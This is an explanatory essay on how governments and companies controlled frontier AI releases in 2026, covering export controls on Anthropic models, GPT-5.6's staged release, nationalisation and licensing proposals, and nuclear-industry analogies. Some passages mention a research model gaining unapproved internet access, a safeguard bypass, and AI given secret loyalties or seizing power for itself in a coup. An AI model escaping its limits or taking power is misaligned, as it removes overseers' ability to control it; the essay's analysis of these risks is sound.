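On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the licence requirement as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

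The government blamed Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials a way to bypass Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier. Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness".

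Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor, that the government had known of them before Fable's release, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. These facts make a political motive plausible, but they do not show that the weakness was harmless.

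#### Was access an export?

The letter cited two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown set out on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The department's own regulations also allow it to tell a company that a licence is required because an item could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

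American export law can also apply to people inside the country. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule fits quite well when a foreign Anthropic employee works directly with the weights. It is much less clear that the company has exported anything to a customer who types a question and receives an answer, because the customer never sees the weights.

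The department's past decisions weaken its case. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reasonably reply that access does pass on part of the technology, because rivals can distil some of a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. With much effort, programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to the code behind it, yet the regulations do not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export.

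Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole. The letter also went beyond the rule on military intelligence, which concerns a short list of states, by applying to every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

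#### How the controls ended

On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable remained unavailable.

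Lutnick had used a doubtful legal power for 18 days when he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, and the government obtained commitments in return. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

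Foreign governments had no part in this. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later. Chatham House criticises the order for also cutting off allied countries' AI safety institutes, which could have helped test the models.

### The launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the same day Lutnick partially exempted Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, and said it would at first release them only to a small group of customers, as the government had requested. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand.

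No licence or order backed the request. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their strongest models for voluntary review. OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers and received comments on it, according to *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* in The Indian Express. Nobody outside the process knew how officials made their choices.

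The government was again concerned about security. Kundu reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, had raised objections. Officials reportedly feared attacks on public and military infrastructure, and wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

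OpenAI agreed to the process because it expected cooperation to lead to the earliest public launch. But the company argued that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems, and should not become permanent. Altman did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

That expectation proved correct. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The government then permitted a wider release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. All three models went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared for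 release through a government access process.

OpenAI could legally have refused. But if Sacks's account of the dispute with Anthropic is right, the government had shown what it might do to a company that turned down a request just two weeks before OpenAI announced the limited launch. Companies are less free to refuse when officials could use such a power, even if a court might not uphold it.

The process was still better in some respects than the treatment of Anthropic. Officials examined the models before the public launch, so no customer lost a tool they already relied on, and the government's technical staff could question the people who built the models. However, the process had no published standard for OpenAI to meet and no formal way to appeal.

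### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models without a government order, after one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause, which ended on 1 October, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to Axios, it had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August.

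By November, OpenAI was running its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. These changes matter because a chief executive's order to stop has little effect if the company has no way to carry it out, or if a model can get around it.

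The pause is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but weaker evidence that the public can rely on companies to do so. OpenAI itself decided how serious the fault was, how long to stop and when its repairs were good enough. No outside body had clear power to prevent it from restarting after one day.

### Who decided

| | Build | Release | Use | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
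| **Claude at the Pentagon** | Anthropic | Anthropic supplied it, and the Pentagon approved it after tests | The Pentagon, within two limits that Anthropic set by contract | The Pentagon, by removing it from its own systems |
| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | Anthropic | Anthropic at first, then the Commerce Department | Anthropic set the rules, but the department decided who could return first | The department barred foreigners, and Anthropic shut off everyone |
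| **GPT-5.6** | OpenAI | OpenAI, with the government's agreement | Early customers whom OpenAI proposed and officials approved | Nobody stopped it, though officials delayed it |
| **OpenAI's research models** | OpenAI | None took place | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI |

In every case, a company decided to build the model. Chatham House observes that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to give up a model it had trained. Government control of nuclear weapons starts much earlier, with the material and the factory.

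At the start of 2026, Amodei and Altman could each release a model when their companies judged it ready. By July, both had waited for an official's permission, one because of a letter and the other because of a request. They still chose what to offer, and the government could only delay or restrict it.

The officials who intervened all worked for the president. Congress had passed no law on when the government may hold back a frontier model, and judges got involved only after officials had acted. A future administration could use the same powers more harshly, or never use them at all. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal theory was at least plausible. But he concluded that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set proper standards and a defined process.

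## Who would hold authority if the state took over

The officials who intervened in 2026 could delay a model or cut off its users, but the companies that built the models still owned them. Some people want the state to take over developing the models. They usually call this nationalisation, which means transferring ownership or control of a private company or project to the state. Ownership and control can be transferred separately, so who makes the final decisions would depend on the kind of takeover.

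| Form | Who owns the system | Who runs the work | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | The state | Public employees | Officials |
| Government-owned plant run by a contractor | The state | A company or university | Officials on what to make, the contractor on much of the method |
| Full nationalisation | The state, after taking over an existing company | Usually the company's old staff | Officials, or a board they appoint |
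| Part shareholding | Private investors and the state | The company | Whoever has enough votes, which may not include the state |
| Contracts and vetoes | Private investors | The company | The company, except where a contract or law gives officials a say |

The United States rarely takes over whole companies. During the financial crisis of the late 2000s it bought large stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG, but SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* points out that these were rescues and that the government later sold its shares.

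### Who ran the bomb factories

The American nuclear weapons programme has relied mostly on contractors. During the Second World War the Army hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California to run Los Alamos. DuPont charged its costs plus one dollar, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. From 1949 the telephone company AT&T took no profit for managing the Sandia laboratory, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons.

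The government owned the nuclear weapons sites and everything they produced. Contractors hired the staff and managed the daily work, officials decided what to build, and the president approved bomb production each year. The contractors had little to gain from rushing or selling widely, since the government paid their costs and was the only customer.

The contractors still had influence, because their engineers often understood the work better than the officials did. DuPont's engineers gave the first large Hanford reactor about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. Soon after it started in September 1944, the reactor shut down because a by-product was absorbing too many neutrons. The operators got it running properly by loading the extra channels.

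Under a similar contract for AI, the government would own the data centre and the weights, and engineers from OpenAI or Anthropic would train the models. Officials would have the final say on whether to build, release, use or stop a model, but they would depend on the contractor to tell them what the model could do. The contractor would also shape how the model behaved after delivery, as Anthropic did with the Claude models it supplied to the Pentagon. Contractor staff might also be able to leave with a copy of the weights, which isn't a risk with the warheads that contractors assemble at a government plant in Texas.

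### Proposals for a government project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a government AI project in "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing companies. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

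Aschenbrenner did not expect the researchers to become government employees. He compared their likely relationship with the government to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and noted that this would give companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. He still expected the government to take command. Congress would know about the project, unlike the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret even from the vice-president, and the Senate would confirm its key officials. Companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

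He called this a prediction, but he also argued for it. In his view, only the state could protect the weights from Chinese spies, and only the state had a tested chain of command. He also thought a single project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems, whereas competing companies would have to agree to slow down. He was not confident the government would do it well.

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, the commission defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental task. General Groves controlled the wartime project he paid for, whereas the commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. That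 would give companies public money without giving the public any authority over what they built, unless officials wrote it into the contracts.

Neither proposal would automatically solve the security problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of research, concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. A merged project would probably hire many of those developers' employees.

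According to Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. He did not explain who would command the project. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he also called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

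#### Control by stages

*Soft Nationalization*, published in 2024 by the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts that the government will take control gradually, without buying the companies outright. It lists thirteen sets of measures, including government oversight of daily operations, limits on customers, vetting of staff and partial shareholdings. Officials could combine these measures as their fears grew. The government could get what it wanted for national security without full ownership, which would mean buying or seizing parts of some of the world's largest companies.

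A reader objected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. That may be true, but the original prediction has been accurate so far. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter barring foreigners from two models, although it owned no shares in Anthropic.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts export controls, subsidies and dependence on government contracts as nationalisation that has already begun. This definition is too broad to be useful, because the companies still choose what to research and train.

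The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control when it withheld Mythos from the public. Anthropic did concede that some models are too dangerous for an ordinary product launch, but not that the state should own them or even choose who gets them.

### Shares, votes and money

The Trump administration's recent deals show that a government's authority over a company can differ greatly from its ownership stake. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and got no seats on the board. It obtained no ordinary stake in U.S. Steel, but its "golden share" lets it veto plant closures and some other major decisions.

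OpenAI's offer is closer to the Intel deal. In July 2026 the company was in early talks to give the government 5 per cent of its shares, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). That stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted other American developers to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. The plan might need an act of Congress.

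The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) notes that nobody had settled whether the shares would carry votes. OpenAI's non-profit foundation legally controls the company, so even voting shares would give the government money but almost no authority.

The money could still affect how officials use the authority they already have. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI release. If an order cut the company's value by a tenth, the public's shares would lose about $4.3 billion. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic saw the offer as a way to win favour with the administration. Kalash suggests putting the shares in a separate fund with few or no voting rights, run by people who do not regulate or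 buy AI. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but a president who had promised voters a dividend might still hesitate to restrict the companies paying it.

#### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have votes in AI companies as well as money from them. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to a public fund, which would then own half the company. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI work.

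A seven-member commission would vote the shares. Congress would draw up a bipartisan list of candidates, the president would nominate members from it, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also choose members of each company's board. Sen. Bernie Sanders describes this as equal representation with the power to block harmful decisions in his office's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. These directors would have to pursue goals such as public safety and worker welfare even when that cost the company money.

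The bill would give the commission something close to a veto over training and releasing models at every large American developer, because half the votes is enough to block a decision that needs a majority but not to force one through. It would not let the commission run the developers, and it would give the president no direct command. The commission's independence would depend partly on whether a president could dismiss its members.

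The financial benefit is less certain than the authority. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. A 5 per cent annual payout would total $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

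American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, warns that having one owner in every boardroom would weaken competition. Someone worried about a race between developers might see this as an advantage, because a common owner could make them slow down together. However, the bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, which might rule out such a slowdown.

Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute raises another objection, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. He doubts that a government can regulate, investigate and buy from a company neutrally while owning part of it. The bill has almost no chance of passing the present Congress. But CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump later told TIME he "might" take stakes in the two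 companies, citing the Intel deal, which gave the government no board seats.

Public ownership could also relieve companies of responsibility for the harm they cause. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, suspects that some developers want this. In NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, he says that a company facing unlimited liability can escape it only by asking the government to take it over. Sanders's bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but full nationalisation, which Ackerman favours, would leave taxpayers owning the company when claims for damages arrived.

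### The danger of a coup

The main objection to a single government project is that a president could use it to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody can take over a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions, and these people can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. The troops did not do so, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

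AI could weaken this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues consider systems that surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers. A leader with such systems would need the cooperation of fewer people, and might have the systems trained to obey him alone. Someone could also give a model a secret loyalty that its other users would struggle to detect.

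The number of AI projects then matters. If several developers have similar systems, people resisting a coup may have access to some of them. If the government has merged the developers into one project under the president, he may control all the best systems.

The point about soldiers and officials is well supported, but the claim that AI could replace enough of them is still a forecast. It is more plausible for surveillance and cyberattacks than for occupying a parliament. Whether the systems would obey an unlawful order depends on their training. A model that reliably refused to help with a coup might be a better safeguard than an army, because every copy would refuse. But the government might not accept such a model. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court in Washington treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as a manipulation that could justify banning the supplier.

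A coup that relied on AI would also be dangerous for the plotter. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that someone using AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily have people oversee it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take power for itself.

#### Elections, courts and company heads

Supporters of a government project reply that company heads have no public mandate, whereas a president has to win an election, obey court rulings and get money from Congress. Nobody proposes giving companies nuclear weapons to restrain the government's use of its own. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report by Davidson and colleagues, lists the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup, alongside heads of state and military officials. Aschenbrenner worries that a chief executive with superintelligence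 could overthrow the government. He adds that the American military could already seize power, but that laws, courts and officers' refusal to follow illegal orders have prevented it.

This is a good argument against leaving command with a company. It is less reassuring about giving it to the president, because the safeguards Aschenbrenner relies on need people to carry them out. A court can order a president to stop, but marshals, officers and civil servants have to act on the order. If AI replaces many of these people, two centuries of restraint are a weaker guide. Courts can also take months to rule, as they did in Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon.

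In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, the research group behind the coup report, found that merging Western AGI projects into one would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China. The effect on security was unclear, since a single project would be easier to guard but would attract more determined spies. The clearest effect was a greater concentration of power, so Forethought tentatively opposed a merger. Its analysis leaves room for a strong government role in which officials supervise several developers, and neither the government nor any one developer has exclusive access to the best systems.

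A government can also forbid a technology without acquiring it. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a ban on superintelligence, notes that states already ban chemical weapons. The website advocates treaties that would stop governments from building superintelligence too. Such a ban would need enforcement, but it would not give a president a new instrument of power the way a successful government project would.

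### Would a state project be safer?

A state project would not have to please investors or win customers. It could spend months testing a model without losing revenue and keep a dangerous one from the public. The nuclear programme had these advantages too, but it was often rushed and had serious accidents.

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, but almost nobody followed him, and the government continued the project. State control had given officials the authority to stop the work but had not made them any more likely to do so.

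After the war, the United States had a new reason to hurry, which was competition with the Soviet Union. In March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, two and a half times what its designers had expected, because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died. The designers were among the best physicists in the country, and they had no commercial reason to cut corners.

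In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. Engineers like him spent years pressing for safer designs, and no American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which is an impressive record for a state programme. But the engineers improved the weapons over decades, after accidents that could have been much worse, while AI developers now replace their best models within months.

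Governments also had reasons to hide their mistakes. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale in Britain caught fire after officials had pushed it hard to make material for the hydrogen bomb programme. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full inquiry report secret, and the public did not see it for thirty years. In Colorado, the US Department of Energy owned the Rocky Flats weapons plant and needed its output, but was also supposed to check how the contractor ran it. FBI agents raided the plant in 1989, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

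Secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to find faults, so a state project would need an independent body that could inspect it and order it to stop. The Manhattan Project had no such body, and Aschenbrenner's plan relies mainly on Congress and the confirmation of officials for oversight.

### China's arrangement

China built its atomic bomb in state institutes, but it has left most frontier AI to companies. DeepSeek belongs largely to its founder, Moonshot is a start-up with outside investors, and Alibaba is publicly traded. The Communist Party directs these companies without owning most of them. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules also require the output to reflect "core socialist values". A 2017 law requires organisations to help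 the intelligence services.

The Chinese state sometimes buys a small stake in a company to get a seat on its board. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of a key subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI might not give the American government a seat. Chinese officials can also intervene suddenly. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to begin.

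The arrangement therefore relies on vetoes, like the American interventions of 2026, but the party has more control over the companies and fewer limits on its authority. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win in one court, while a Chinese developer has no comparable prospect because the party also controls the courts.

Even so, Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, so the party can't control how people use them. A government that saw these models as it sees warheads would not allow this. Americans who call for a Manhattan Project to beat China would be copying how China built its bomb, not how its companies came within months of the best American models.

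## Private companies under public licence

Private companies in the United States run nuclear power reactors under public licence. A licensing system allows a private party to build or release something only with prior public permission. Under such a system for AI, companies would keep the models they make, but a public body could refuse permission to build or release them.

### How companies entered the nuclear industry

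Until 1954 the US government owned all the fissile material in the country and every plant that could make much of it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that "the fearful engines of atomic might are not ours alone" (quoted in The National Interest) and offered to share peaceful nuclear technology. The Soviet Union and Britain were already building nuclear power stations. In August 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 Atomic Energy Act so that American companies could build them too.

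Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company that wanted to run a reactor first had to describe its site and design to the Atomic Energy Commission and apply for a construction permit. After building the reactor, it had to apply for an operating licence, which could last up to forty years. The Commission had to find that the public would have "adequate protection", a phrase Congress did not define. It could inspect the plant afterwards and suspend or revoke the licence. People whose interests were at stake could ask for a hearing and then challenge the result in a federal court of appeals.

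Reactor designers also needed information that was still secret. From 1955 the Commission issued access permits, which let a company with a civilian project read the relevant Restricted Data once its staff had security clearances. The company had to protect the data under the government's rules. No company could apply for a licence to own a bomb. At first the Commission kept ownership of reactor fuel and leased it to the companies.

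A dispute near Detroit exposed a weakness in the two-step procedure. In 1956 the Commission's own safety advisers reported that they did not know enough about a new type of reactor to be sure it would be safe at its planned site on the shore of Lake Erie. The Commission issued the construction permit anyway. Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit seven to two, because the Commission still had to make a full safety finding before the reactor could operate. Justice William Douglas warned in dissent that by then the company would have spent millions and the momentum would be on its side. The reactor got its operating licence, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though no one was injured. An AI developer that had already spent billions of dollars on a model would put a licensing body under the same pressure.

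Companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. A government study in 1957 estimated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which provided up to $500 million of public money on top of the private insurance and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case. Congress later moved most of the cost to the reactor owners, who must all contribute if one of them has a serious accident, but it kept a cap on liability.

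In 1964 Congress let companies own enriched uranium, which they had previously leased from the government, and it later ended the leases. The government kept enriching uranium in its own plants because the same process can produce material for bombs. Power companies could now own their fuel, but they still needed a licence to hold it.

For twenty years, the Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Hearings in the early 1970s revealed that some of its experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work, and that their superiors had played down these doubts. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no duty to promote the industry, and gave research and weapons production to a separate agency.

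### Private research on secret subjects

The 1954 Act suited companies that wanted to build power stations but was more awkward for a company with its own idea in a classified field.

In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who had advised the Commission, worked out how lasers might crush a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fused and released energy. KMS Industries, a Michigan company, set up KMS Fusion to develop the idea as a power source. A hydrogen bomb also works by crushing fusion fuel, so the Commission treated the work as Restricted Data. It also questioned how much Brueckner had learned from government secrets. After long negotiations, it let the company continue at its own expense under government secrecy rules.

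In May 1974 KMS Fusion produced fusion by crushing a pellet with lasers, apparently before any government laboratory had done so. But the company was running out of money, and it could not show ordinary investors the secret work they would be paying for. Its founder, Kip Siegel, had a fatal stroke in March 1975 while testifying to a congressional committee. The company came to depend on government contracts.

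A private Australian company developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. In 2001 the US Department of Energy declared parts of it Restricted Data, and the company accepted this because it wanted American partners and customers. The SILEX and KMS Fusion cases therefore don't show whether the US government could impose secrecy on an inventor who wanted nothing from it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a SILEX laser enrichment plant in North Carolina in 2012, though the licence holder never built it. The American Physical Society had asked the regulator to consider, before licensing such plants, whether they would help the technology spread. A laser plant might be small enough to hide, and a successful one would show other governments that the method was worth copying. The regulator rejected the request in 2013, holding that its existing rules were enough, so a plant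 could meet every condition of its licence without a separate assessment of whether it would help the technology spread. An AI licence that covered only what customers might do with a model would similarly ignore what rivals could learn from the model.

### Voluntary arrangements

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that contains most of the parts of a licensing system. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order requires several agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may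 then give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, and nobody can enforce it against the government in court.

The 30 days of government access come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may then have the model to themselves. Officials originally planned 90 days of government access but shortened the period to reassure the industry.

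Ten days after the order was signed, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, which cast doubt on whether the framework was really voluntary. Two features of the order also push companies to take part. Reddy observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that because the test is secret, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking. Participating companies also get a say in which customers receive the model first. Officials reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

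The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September is further from a licence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company training a frontier model should monitor the model's abilities and behaviour, have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The signatories did not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards the auditors apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties. An auditor who found a dangerous model could tell the company's board but could not stop the company from releasing it.

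Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its four steps into law, but they were still voluntary in early December.

### Proposals for binding rules

Amodei's aviation-style proposal of June 2026 would require any model trained with more than a set amount of compute to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do so. The government could block a model only for an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he did not say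 how it would work.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The fullest summary is in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under his proposal, regulators could block training and in-house use as well as release, and every frontier company would have to admit the outside evaluators he had proposed in September, much as banks admit supervisors. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. He would not exempt licensed companies from lawsuits, so they would lack the kind of protection Congress gave the nuclear industry in 1957.

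The framework Representative Pramila Jayapal released on 1 October would license AI companies as well as their products. A company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Each charter would expire after ten years unless renewed. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that executives would also have to certify their companies' safety every three months under penalty of perjury. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both.

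Jayapal models her charters on banking, but an office of the Treasury charters today's national banks. Her rule for large companies is closer to how Congress itself once chartered the Second Bank of the United States. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of that charter in 1832, an election year, after a political fight over the bank's power. An AI company whose charter came up for renewal could face a similar fight, even if its models were safe.

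A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and license other advanced AI. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then submit plans before starting work and obtain final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, lists a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for offenders and compares it with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty".

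The table compares these arrangements with a reactor licence. For the two congressional proposals, the last column assumes the general American rule that courts can review an agency's final decision unless Congress says otherwise.

| | What triggers it | Who tests | Standard | Who may refuse | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactor licence** | Building or running a reactor | The applicant, with checks by the regulator | "Adequate protection" of the public | The regulator | A hearing, then a federal court |
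| **June executive order** | A classified measure of hacking ability | Security agencies | Classified | Formally nobody | None |
| **September accord** | Training or releasing a frontier model | The company and an outside auditor | Not settled | Only the company | None, since nobody outside can refuse |
| **Amodei's proposals** | Compute in June, with capability limits added in November | An agency or authorised private testers | No unacceptable risk in the named areas | The government | Unspecified protection against arbitrary decisions |
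| **Jayapal's charters** | Operating as an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | Government facilities | Proof of safety | Congress or the new authority | Courts, but not against a refusal by Congress |
| **Sanders and Casar's bill** | Developing advanced AI | The new department | Rules the department would write, plus a ban on superintelligence | The department | Courts |

None of the three binding proposals was law in early December 2026. Jayapal had not yet turned her framework into a bill or defined an "AI company". Sanders plans to reintroduce his legislation in the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Amodei had not given numbers for his capability limits.

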